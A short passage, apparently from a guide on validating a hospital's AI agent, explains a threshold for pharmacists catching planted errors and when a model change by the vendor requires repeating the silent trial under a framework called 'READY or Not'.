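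The last entry uses 80 instead of 72 to allow for luck. If pharmacists' true catch rate were 72%, they would catch more than 80 of 100 planted errors only about 3% of the time. The hospital should write this entry before the practice queue starts. The entry on the sweep also records something the staff didn't vary, so readers can question it.

The page also needs updating when the system changes. Under *READY or Not*, an organisation can recalculate its results if only an assumption changes, but it has to run the agent again if the agent, its tools or the kinds of case change materially. So when the vendor replaces the model on day 60, the hospital would have to repeat the silent trial. It could keep the results from the practice queue only if the new model's errors are about as easy to spot as the errors the hospital planted.
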